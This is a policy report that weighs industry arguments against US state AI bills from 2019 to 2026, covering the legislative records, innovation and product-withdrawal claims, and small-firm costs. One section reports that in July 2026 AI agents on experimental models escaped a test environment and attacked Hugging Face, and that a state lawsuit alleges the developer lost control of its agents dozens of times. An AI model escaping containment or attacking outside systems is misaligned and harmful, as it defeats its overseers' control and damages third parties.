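# Industry Arguments Against US State AI Bills, 2019 to 2026, and Which Proved Accurate

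## The bills, the opponents and the public record

Most American law on artificial intelligence comes from the states, because Congress has not passed a general AI statute. Since 2019 state legislators have introduced two broad kinds of bill. Algorithmic accountability bills put duties on those who build or use automated systems that make decisions about people. Frontier model bills put safety or disclosure duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Trade associations, AI companies and investors have opposed many bills of both kinds. In letters and testimony, they repeatedly argue that the rules will drive innovation elsewhere, fall hardest on small firms, expose trade secrets, duplicate existing law, rest on vague definitions, and leave companies with a patchwork of conflicting laws. Some of the bills have since become law, so at least some of these claims can be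 compared with what happened.

### Three families of bills

The oldest group of bills covers government use of automated decision systems (ADS), software that makes or helps make decisions about people. Bills also call this software ADT, ADMT or, in hiring, AEDT. Agencies use it to set benefits, score risk and flag fraud, and much of the early case for regulating it came from lawsuits. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2021) told a Washington State Senate committee that Idaho had built a tool for allotting Medicaid home care from a very small set of records. Two thirds of those records were incomplete, inaccurate or unverifiable. After the state removed them, 733 remained, which a court found too few for a reliable system.

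A second group of bills covers private firms' consequential decisions, meaning those with a major effect on a person's life, such as decisions on jobs, loans, homes, school places or medical care. These bills usually divide duties between the developer, which builds the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. Earlier versions relied on impact assessments, in which a firm reviews its own system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards in writing. New York City's Local Law 144 relies instead on a bias audit, an outside test of whether a hiring tool selects some groups less often than others. The last text of California's AB 1018, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, had dropped impact assessments. It would have required deployers to give certain disclosures to anyone who received an adverse outcome and offer them an appeal.

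Frontier model bills are the third family and concern catastrophe more than unfairness. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the California and New York laws require developers of large advanced models to create protocols against events such as a biological attack, power outage or large-scale hack. Illinois added an independent auditor to review whether developers follow their own policies.

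California's AB 2013, which fits none of the three, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It is one of the few AI disclosure requirements already in force.

| Year | Bill | Subject | Fate as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Washington HB 1655 | Government ADS | Cleared one House committee in reduced form, then died |
| 2021 | Washington SB 5116 | Government ADS | Failed in 2021 and again in 2022 |
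| 2021 | New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring tools | Took effect January 2023; enforcement began July 2023 |
| 2023 | California AB 331 | Consequential decisions | Died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee |
| 2024 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Consequential decisions | Became law May 2024; legislature repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect |
| 2024 | California AB 2930 | Consequential decisions | Passed the Assembly; never had a final Senate vote |
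| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Frontier models | Governor Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
| 2024 | California AB 2013 | Training data disclosure | Became law September 2024; in force since January 2026 |
| 2025 | Virginia HB 2094 | Consequential decisions | Governor Youngkin vetoed it, March 2025 |
| 2025 | Texas HB 149 | Mainly bans on intentional misuse of AI | Became law June 2025; in force since January 2026 |
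| 2025 | California AB 1018 | Consequential decisions, private and public | Passed the Assembly; died in the Senate when the session ended, August 2026 |
| 2025 | California SB 53 | Frontier models | Became law September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
| 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Frontier models | Became law December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| 2026 | Colorado SB 26-189 | Consequential decisions | Became law May 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
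| 2026 | Connecticut SB 5 | AI rules for private firms | Unconfirmed |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models, with audits | Passed; Governor Pritzker reportedly signed it |
| 2026 | California SB 947 | ADS in discipline and firing | Governor Newsom signed it, 30 September 2026 |

A few of these entries have weaker evidence than the others. FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems*, a log of every action on AB 1018, ends on 30 August 2026 with the bill awaiting a Senate vote. The session closed the next day, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It was the second year of a two-year session, as Alajaji (2026) notes in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, so the bill could not carry over again. On Illinois, Jones (2026) confirms in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence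 Regulation This Year* that the audit bill passed. The evidence for the governor's signature is a Chinese-language news item, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, which wrongly describes New York's RAISE Act as a law about chatbots. The RAISE Act's starting date comes from AI Law Tracker, a compliance site that still listed Colorado's repealed act as enacted two months after the repeal. WilmerHale counts Connecticut among the states with an AI audit framework in law, which is consistent with SB 5 having passed but does not prove it.

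Of the seventeen measures, only four were certainly in force in early December 2026: Local Law 144, AB 2013, SB 53 and Texas HB 149. None of the Washington bills on government systems passed. The second family of measures has been contested the longest, and its only clear example in force is Local Law 144, a city ordinance on hiring tools.

### Who opposes, and where they say so

Opponents of the bills include the tech industry and general business lobbies, which do much of the lobbying. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) has led the coalitions against California's bills on automated decision systems (ADS). The US Chamber of Commerce, which says it reaches more than three million businesses, works across states. In its letter to Colorado's attorney general, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it asked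 for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

The technology associations include TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents communications and technology firms that employ more than 1.6 million people, by Jones's figure. NetChoice often follows its lobbying with lawsuits against state internet laws. BSA represents makers of business software and has endorsed impact assessments for high-risk systems in principle, so its objections tend to concern who must do what. Chamber of Progress presents itself as centre-left and takes funding from large technology companies. Investors and individual companies are most visible on frontier bills. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047, and OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters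 against it.

Many opponents do not build AI. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's position on AB 1018 as "Oppose Through Coalition". LAist reported that the bill had more than 70 opponents by September 2025. That count shows broad opposition, but dozens of organisations can sign one coalition letter, so the opponents may have made only one set of arguments.

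Positions on a bill enter the public record by several routes, and AB 1018 went through most of them. A California bill goes first to policy committees in the house where it starts. Interested groups send letters beforehand, and committee staff write an analysis that explains existing law, describes the bill and lists its supporters and opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025) is one such analysis. A bill that costs the state money then goes to an appropriations committee, which can place it on a "suspense file" and later release or hold it. AB 331 was held there, but AB 1018 was released in both houses. It passed the Assembly 50 to 16 and the Senate Judiciary Committee 11 to 2.

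The bill then stalled on the Senate floor. On 13 September 2025 a senator moved it to the inactive file. *1018 Legislative Update* (2025), by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, called this a pause for further talks with stakeholders and the governor's office. The Senate took the bill up again on 21 August 2026, amended it twice in a week, and never voted on it. At the floor stage, groups switch from letters to one-page "floor alerts" for members about to vote. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) ranks opponents' demands. The first is to limit the bill to high-risk tools that replace humans, and the second is to remove the notices and the rights to correct and appeal.

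A group whose letter says "oppose unless amended" formally promises to drop its opposition if legislators make named changes, while a plain "oppose" includes no such promise. Groups also keep their own scorecards, such as CalChamber's annual vote record (CalChamber, 2025), which labels the bills it dislikes most "cost drivers". After the 2024 session, CalChamber described itself as instrumental in stopping AB 2930. A lobby has reasons to overstate its influence to its members, so this claim is good evidence of what CalChamber wanted but weaker evidence of why the bill died. None of these records covers private meetings with legislators or the governor's staff.

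### The 2019 hearing in Washington State

Washington's HB 1655, sponsored by Representative Hudgins, was among the first state bills on automated decision systems in government. A House committee heard it on 6 February 2019. The Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1655* (2019), written by non-partisan staff, summarises the testimony. The five speakers in favour were Hudgins, one representative each from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and two people from the University of Washington. They described risk scores that recommended different sentences for the same crime, and a Texas school district where no employee could explain the system that rated its teachers.

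The staff wrote "None" under "Opposed". One witness, James McMahan of the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs, registered as "Other". According to the staff summary, he said that humans already make the decisions in law enforcement, where an algorithm's output is at best an investigative lead. He also said it was unclear whether the bill would cover agencies that had automated Static-99R, a tool that scores sex offenders' risk.

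Sixteen days later the committee approved a much weaker substitute. It removed the ban on agencies' use of ADS, the minimum standards for using them, the accountability reports that agencies would have had to produce, and the private right of action, which would have let injured people sue. It kept an inventory of state systems, a ban on discrimination by ADS, and an instruction to the state's chief privacy officer to write rules. The rules had to address any bias that the inventory found, but they were due on 1 January 2020, eleven months before the inventory. Members of both parties signed the report recommending the substitute. The bill went no further.

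The bill lost its strongest parts even though no company or trade association was on record against it. The staff report gives no reason for the cuts. Possible reasons include cost, since the bill had a preliminary fiscal note, and quiet resistance from agencies. The report also doesn't rule out industry lobbying outside the hearing. The sheriffs' witness made two points at the hearing that industry later used. One was that the law should not cover tools that merely assist a human, which was CalChamber's first demand on AB 1018 seven years later.

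The record of the next four years in Washington suggests that the main opponents were state agencies. The fullest account is The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state* (2023), by Jon Pincus, a technologist who testified for the bills, so it gives an advocate's view. Senator Bob Hasegawa brought a similar bill, SB 5116, in 2021. It failed, but a budget clause created a working group of agency officials, researchers and advocates, which reached consensus on recommendations. That consensus broke down over statutory language. When a revised bill reached a hearing in 2022, the state's chief privacy officer, who had run the working group, testified against it. So did the governor's office, which warned that the bill could endanger systems the state depended on. The legislature settled for a funded inventory, but Governor Inslee vetoed the funding.

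Pincus names industry opponents at the February 2023 hearing on the next version of the bill, SB 5356. About 790 people and organisations signed in for the bill and 19 signed in against it, including the governor's office, the state's technology agency, TechNet and the Washington Technology Industry Association. The committee let the bill lapse. By then the estimated cost over the first two years had risen from $8.5 million for the 2021 bill to $23 million.

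Other states had seen organised opposition earlier. The Nexus of Privacy quotes an early 2022 article by Todd Feathers in The Markup, a technology news site. Feathers reported that large technology companies and government contractors had derailed bills by calling them too broad, and that some had claimed the bills would stop officials from using calculators and spreadsheets. Organised opposition therefore dates from sometime between 2019, when the bills began, and early 2022. In Washington, the government that would have had to comply opposed the bill more consistently than industry did, so "industry killed the bill" is a poor summary of what happened there.

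### Four kinds of claim

Sorting opponents' claims by the type of evidence that could prove them wrong is more useful for judging their accuracy than sorting them by subject. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six US Senate hearings on AI, and sorted it by the stories witnesses told about technology and government. Her method suits a study of influence.

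A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen if the bill passes. For example, CalChamber wrote that AB 1018 would lead to significant liability and to costs that consumers would ultimately bear. Testing such a claim requires evidence of what happened under a comparable law, meaning one that is in force and imposes duties similar to those in the opposed bill.

A *statement of law* is a claim about what other law already requires or forbids. Examples are the claim that civil rights statutes already cover biased software, the claim that federal law preempts (overrides) a state's law, and Crenshaw's complaint that Colorado's draft rules go beyond the text of the statute. Statutes and court rulings settle such claims, sometimes years before any forecast could be checked.

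A statement about a bill's text can be checked in an afternoon against the right version of the bill. In August 2026 CalChamber said that amendments to AB 1018 had not given the attorney general sole power to enforce it. That was accurate, since the text in CalMatters lets "certain public entities, including the Attorney General" sue. The same alert complained that the bill still covered tools that only assist a human, and the definition did include systems that "assist or replace" human judgment. But such statements can quickly become outdated as a bill changes. Any claim about AB 1018's impact assessments was out of date once amendments removed them.

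*Drafting complaints* are objections that a bill's wording is unclear or too broad to work with. According to WilmerHale, CalChamber objected to "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" in SB 947. These complaints are hard to score because they combine a reading of the text with a forecast that employers will struggle. They are also the easiest for legislators to resolve. By 2026, the definition of an ADS in AB 1018 expressly excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters, firewalls and databases. An objector who won that exclusion was right to ask for it, but the complaint does not apply to the amended text.

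A single sentence in a letter often makes several kinds of claim. For example, "This vague bill duplicates existing law and will drive start-ups out" combines a complaint about drafting, a statement about existing law and a forecast, and some of these may be accurate while others are not.

### The verdict scale and its limits

This report rates each claim as borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, or not yet testable. The evidence does not support finer grades, and many forecasts will fall into the last category.

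Amendment is the most common obstacle to checking a prediction, because opponents make the prediction about one text and legislators pass another. The California Senate's floor analysis *Automated decision systems* (2025) records that the amendments of 5 September 2025 to AB 1018 excluded generative AI, added exemptions and shortened how long firms must keep documents. If that version had passed and proved cheap to follow, it would have been little evidence of the cost of the July version. The same problem applies to SB 53, which was weakened after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

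Delay also makes forecasts hard to check. Colorado's 2024 act was the broadest law of its kind in any state, and both opponents and supporters expected it to be the test case. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls it "never implemented" in *A view from DC*. All forecasts of its effects are therefore untested, except those about how firms would behave while waiting for it.

Weak enforcement is harder to see, since a law can be in force and still cost firms nothing if nobody checks compliance. Colorado's attorney general has said that enforcement of the replacement law will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Crenshaw objects that such a policy statement does not bind later decisions, which is a fair concern for businesses. But if enforcement is limited at first, a quiet first year in Colorado would be poor evidence that the law's duties were light. The same caution applies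 to New York City's hiring law.

Finally, the effects of SB 53 are hard to isolate because no one can observe California without it. If AI investment in the state keeps growing, it might have grown faster without the law, and a company that moves to Texas may have moved for the taxes. Comparing states helps only a little, because the states that pass AI laws are also the ones with the most AI companies.

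The laws available for testing are mostly ones that opponents had already softened or accepted, so forecasts of disaster tend to look less accurate than they would have if the original bills had passed. A "not borne out" verdict therefore applies to the law that took effect, and to the bill as introduced only where the duties stayed the same. Supporters sometimes cite a mild law's smooth first year as proof that a stricter version would have been harmless, but that is also a forecast, with no more evidence behind it than the opponents' forecasts about the stricter version.

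## The claim that regulation will drive away innovation

Opponents who warn that a state AI bill will harm innovation usually predict that developers will leave the state or start up elsewhere, that companies will stay where they are but withhold products from the state's residents, or that hospitals, banks and employers will stop using software that makes their decisions faster or fairer. Departures would show up in company addresses and investment figures, withheld products in what residents can download, and abandoned tools in surveys of the firms that used them. A bill could cause one of these harms without the others.

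### The forecasts and the replies

The fullest argument that developers will go elsewhere concerns New York. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, eight organisations and one think-tank researcher opposed a version of the RAISE Act that required annual independent audits and, they feared, might require official approval before a model's release. They argued that developers improve models by releasing them, watching how they fail and revising them, so a delay before each release slows development. In their view, a large company can absorb the delay, but a new one may fail to raise money or may choose a state without the rule. The signatories also objected that the bill held developers responsible for what third parties did with their models, which they expected to deter investors. They said more than 2,000 AI start-ups in New York were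 at risk.

In an August 2024 letter, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor, replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its office. The New York signatories likewise complained that the bill there reached developers "irrespective of their physical location". If so, a developer gains little by leaving, and the pressure falls on its products instead. A law could still deter founders, who may treat it as a sign of stricter ones to come and weigh that alongside taxes and rents when they choose where to start.

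The strongest forecast that companies would withhold products came from opponents in Washington State. In testimony on HB 2157, a 2026 bill on "high-risk" AI systems, CCIA (2026) warned that businesses might "be forced to pull back AI services in Washington entirely". It objected to loosely defined terms such as "substantial factor" and to a private right of action. A company can't estimate its liability if it can't tell which of its products the bill covers and any user can sue it, so withdrawing the product may be the cheapest choice. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, gave the usual reply to such warnings when he told TechCrunch in June 2025 that companies had no economic reason to keep their models out of New York. His argument relies on the size of the market, so it is weaker for Washington than for New York or California.

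The forecast that firms would abandon the tools comes from the 2024 coalition letter on California's AB 2930, which CCIA (2024) published and CalChamber's Ronak Daylami signed for 21 groups. Daylami argued that people discriminate too, and that good software could reduce the harm. If steep fines scared firms off the software, she wrote, they would return to unaided human judgment and the bill would increase the discrimination it was meant to prevent. She also gave the example of an emergency room having to interrupt vital treatment to tell patients about a triage tool and offer them a way to opt out.

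Part of that example does not match the bill's terms. According to the letter, people could opt out only where a decision rested solely on the tool's output, and only if opting out was "technically feasible". Patients would therefore have no right to opt out where clinicians used a tool to help set the order of treatment. The worry about notices was fair, because the duty to give notice covered any tool that was a "controlling factor" in a decision. Daylami's complaint about fines was also fair. The bill set an administrative fine of $10,000 per violation but left unclear how to count violations, so the fine for a flawed assessment of a tool used on 1,000 people could be $10,000 or $10 million.

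### SB 53's first eleven months

SB 53 is the only frontier model law certainly in force, so it offers the best test of whether developers leave. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Developers must publish safety information before they release a model and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Tran, 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

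Tran names OpenAI, Meta, Google and Chamber of Progress among those who lobbied against even this version, warning of duplicate reporting and stifled innovation. After Governor Newsom signed it, the free-market R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* still warned that compliance burdens could be heavy. Other critics of regulation were less worried. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 as more balanced. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also approved, because the law requires disclosure but not approval before release. Its main concern was that quarterly risk summaries would become routine paperwork.

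SB 53 is too mild to test the opponents' forecast well. Staff of the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", and Brookings describes it as an attempt to make years of voluntary commitments enforceable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published such policies voluntarily, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. For these companies, the added burden of SB 53 was having to follow their own policies. Its first year is therefore poor evidence of the effects SB 1047 would have had, since that bill would have added outside audits, a shutdown mechanism and liability for catastrophic harm.

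Compliance is easiest to trace for two companies that took opposite sides on the bill. Anthropic endorsed it, writing that it did so partly because the bill spared smaller companies "unnecessary regulatory burdens". According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic became the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, on 19 December 2025. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, and published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The framework commits OpenAI to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

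OpenAI's releases did not visibly slow. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex by early February, a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. This is the clearest evidence against the forecast, because OpenAI had predicted harm and is based in the state.

But OpenAI may have kept this pace partly by skipping some of the work. In February the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety policy required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread wording that the company called "ambiguous". In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) found that OpenAI had not published the promised risk tiers for any major model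 since May. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control.

If the watchdog is right, OpenAI's record shows that ignoring SB 53 costs little, not that complying does. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest subject to the law's heaviest duties. A penalty this small gives a developer little reason to leave California or to comply carefully.

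### A hacking incident and older laws

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It was close to the kind of event SB 53's supporters had in mind, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said it fell below the law's reporting threshold. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill.

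The state turned to other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued the company on 16 November. The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified.

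The lawsuit against OpenAI complicates both sides' forecasts. It asks for money and for a court order to stop risky activities, which could restrict OpenAI's work far more than SB 53's paperwork does. A coalition of advocacy groups went further on 12 November, suing five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Defeating SB 53 would not have spared OpenAI the nuisance and unfair competition claims, since both rest on older statutes.

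Moving to a state with fewer AI laws would not have removed the risk either. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. Developers who want to avoid frontier laws also have fewer states to move to. New York and Illinois have passed their own, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), names SB 53 as their inspiration. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

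### Departures and investment

No covered developer appears to have left California and blamed SB 53. This is weak evidence that the law has not driven developers away, since companies rarely attribute a move to one law. It is still some evidence, because executives do sometimes blame a particular law. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, and called a California law about pupils' gender identity "the final straw".

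OpenAI, by contrast, changed its position and said in August 2026 that California's SB 53 should go further (Fortune, 2026). An expert told Fortune that stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors, and OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face attack. Its change of position is therefore good evidence that the largest developers can tolerate SB 53, but it is no evidence about start-ups, which might find a stricter law harder to bear.

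Investment and hiring figures are limited evidence of whether regulation drives away innovation. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, his office said that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. It also said that in 2024 the state had 15.7% of American AI job postings, against 8.8% for Texas and 5.8% for New York, and that the Bay Area received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups. These figures provide a baseline from before the law. Full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet, and a higher share for California would not settle the question.

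Suppose AI funding in a state grows from $100 billion to $140 billion in the year after a law takes effect, but would have reached $150 billion without the law. The law reduced investment by $10 billion, yet the published figures show 40% growth. Conversely, in a slump, opponents can blame the law for a fall in investment that has other causes.

Economists deal with this by finding a similar place without the law and comparing the two changes:

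effect of the law = (change in the place with the law) − (change in the place without it)

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a state that passed a law with the change in one that did not, and it works only if the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. No other state is such a match for California, and a single large funding round for one San Francisco company can move the state's funding total by more than any plausible effect of SB 53. Companies also had over three months to adjust between SB 53's signing and the date it took effect, so some of the law's effect may fall in the "before" period.

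The predicted departures have not occurred among the large developers that SB 53 covers. No one can yet test whether regulation has kept start-ups from forming in California, and it may never be possible to do so.

### European venture funding after the GDPR

The best evidence for the opponents comes from Europe, where the comparison was easier to make. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the American figures, the number of EU deals per week fell by 17.6%, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. These effects are large, and the comparison with the United States removes any change that affected both markets equally.

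The study is limited as evidence about state AI bills because it covers only the first few months after the law took effect, when investors may have paused to see how regulators would behave. It also measures the gap between two regions, which can exaggerate the loss in one of them. If an investor who would have backed a Berlin company backs a Boston company instead, Europe loses one deal but the gap widens by two. Even so, this kind of diversion is what opponents of state bills predict.

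*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examined products rather than funding, following 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper's model of the market put the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of the value they got from apps. The study covered one worldwide store and had no unaffected store for comparison, so some of the change may have other causes. The fall in new apps is more worrying than the exits, because many of the apps that left may have had few users, while nobody can know which of the missing new apps would have succeeded.

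These results apply more to some bills than to others. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, and its maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. SB 53 applies to a few very large developers and caps each penalty at $1 million. The GDPR covers a start-up that builds a shopping app but SB 53 does not, so the European studies are almost irrelevant to SB 53.

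AB 2930 was much more like the GDPR. By the coalition's account, it applied to "every industry imaginable", with only a qualified exemption for businesses with fewer than 25 employees, and it required yearly assessments. But the GDPR restricts the collection and use of personal data, which many app companies depend on, while AB 2930 would have regulated only tools that make or control important decisions about people. A new photo app, for example, would have had no obligations under it. The European studies make some loss of investment plausible under a law like AB 2930, mostly among companies that sell hiring, lending or insurance software, but they give no basis for applying the 17.6% figure to it.

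No broad American law on consequential decisions has taken effect, so the forecast about investment under such a law cannot be tested yet. But given the GDPR studies, a supporter who says that broad rules never reduce investment has to explain why Europe was different.

### Products that companies withheld

The prediction that companies would withhold products has the clearest confirmations. In January 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app let users match a selfie with a face in a museum painting, but not in Illinois or Texas. Press reports at the time attributed this to the two states' laws on biometric data, such as measurements of face geometry. In 2022, Meta switched off some of its augmented-reality face effects in the same two states to avoid litigation, though it said that the effects did not use facial recognition and that neither law covered them.

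Meta's explanation closely matches CCIA's argument about Washington. Meta believed its product was legal but pulled it to avoid having to prove that in court, because the possible damages were so large. Illinois lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, so a feature with 100,000 users in the state could create a liability of $100 million or more, which is more than a free face filter would earn. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the law, but the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, so liability there can also grow with the number of users.

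Companies withhold products when liability grows with each user and the product earns little per user. HB 2157's private right of action, with the statutory damages that CCIA described, could have led companies to withhold cheap or free services. AB 2930's fines could have done the same if courts had counted each affected person as a separate violation. SB 53 penalizes the developer's own failures and caps the penalties, and no company appears to have kept a model out of California because of them.

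After Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, the Associated Press reported that Ash, an AI therapy app, had stopped serving users there and was urging them to write to their legislators. The legislature intended this result, so it is hard to count as an unintended consequence. Residents still lost a product that some may have found useful.

Larger companies have withheld or withdrawn more important products abroad. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The following month Meta said it would not release its next multimodal AI model there, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority.

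Some of these absences were short. ChatGPT returned to Italy within a month, after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks, and Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025. A delay of a month or a year does harm residents, but less than permanently losing the product would. Companies also have a reason to blame regulators in public, since withholding a product helps them lobby. Apple was in several disputes over the Digital Markets Act when it announced the delay.

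The forecast has proved partly accurate. Companies have withheld products from particular states, even where they thought the law did not apply. The known cases involve single features, biometric or competition rules, or outright bans. In none of them did a company pull all its AI services from a state, which is what CCIA predicted for Washington. The RAISE Act will further test the forecast when it takes effect in January 2027, although the enacted version is milder than the one the coalition attacked.

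### Whether employers dropped their hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 should be the best test of whether firms abandon useful tools. Employers that use a covered tool must pay for a bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Opponents expect these burdens to drive employers back to reading CVs by hand.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. These figures don't show how many of the 391 had stopped using a tool. An employer without a published audit might never have used such a tool, might have dropped it because of the law, or might be breaking the law. It might also have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The researchers called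 the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful.

The Society for Human Resource Management's national surveys found that 43% of organisations used AI for personnel tasks in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier. A general retreat from such tools is therefore very unlikely, but these figures do not show New York City separately, and use might have grown more slowly there. A proper test would compare the tools the same employers used before and after July 2023, inside and outside the city.

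Even a confirmed fall in use would not prove the opponents' point, because their argument also requires the abandoned tools to be fairer than the people who replace them. Daylami wrote that the technologies "could" reduce human bias, and some surely do. But an employer has most reason to drop a tool when it expects an audit to show that the tool selects some groups much less often than others. The law works as intended if employers drop those tools, but applicants lose if the cost of an audit leads employers to drop fair tools as well. Separating the two cases would take audit results for the abandoned tools, which employers have no duty to publish once they stop using them, so the forecast that regulation will make firms give up helpful tools cannot yet be tested.

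## The claim that small firms will bear the cost

Opponents of state AI bills predict that compliance will cost small firms far more per worker than large ones, and that lawsuits will expose small firms to losses they cannot absorb. There is better evidence on lawsuits than on compliance costs, because Illinois has let people sue over biometric data since 2008.

### The fixed-cost argument

An employer with ten workers and an employer with a thousand both have to read a new statute, write a policy and document how their hiring software works. Much of that work does not grow with the firm, and the cost of that part is a hundred times higher per worker for the smaller firm. The larger firm can also spread the cost over more sales, so it needs a smaller price rise to recover it.

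CalChamber argued in a policy brief, *Automated Decision-Making Tools* (2025), that firms would have to hire experts to do impact assessments, and that small firms might not be able to afford them. AB 2930 also required a governance programme, meaning internal procedures for managing the risk of discrimination. A small business may have one employee who handles human resources, and that person has probably never built such a programme for complex software.

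The coalition letter in CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), signed on behalf of 21 groups, also cited the cost of opt-outs. A firm that lets people refuse the software has to keep a manual process running beside it. A large employer can assign staff to that, but a small one loses the time the software was supposed to save and may stop using it, which CalChamber said would widen the gap between small and large businesses.

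Penalties are also harder on small firms. AB 1018 allowed civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and CalChamber read the bill as allowing them even when nobody was harmed. A $25,000 penalty would take a quarter of a small firm's $100,000 annual profit, but a negligible share of a national retailer's.

Supporters reply that most small firms buy their tools, so a law can put most of the work on the developer, who does it once for all its customers. The late text of AB 2930, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2930 (Automated decision systems)* (2024), let a deployer skip its own assessment before using a tool if it used the tool as the developer intended, made no substantial changes, and received the developer's assessment and documentation. If an assessment costs $200,000, a developer with 1,000 customers would have to recover $200 from each, while a start-up with ten customers would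 have to recover $20,000 from each. This arrangement therefore helps small deployers more than small developers.

Supporters also care about the people affected by these decisions. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee described AB 2930 as a way to let people know when a tool was being used to judge them, opt out of it, and correct wrong data. Rejected applicants have the same interest in those rights whether the employer is large or small.

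### Where the Chamber's $16,000 comes from

The best-known figure for this claim comes from Crenshaw and Richards (2025), who wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that California's new privacy rules would cost each small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year. They argued that a coffee shop owner would therefore "think twice about using AI" to expand into other states. The cost would be about $1,600 per worker for a firm of ten, compared with about $16 per worker for a firm of a thousand that paid the same amount.

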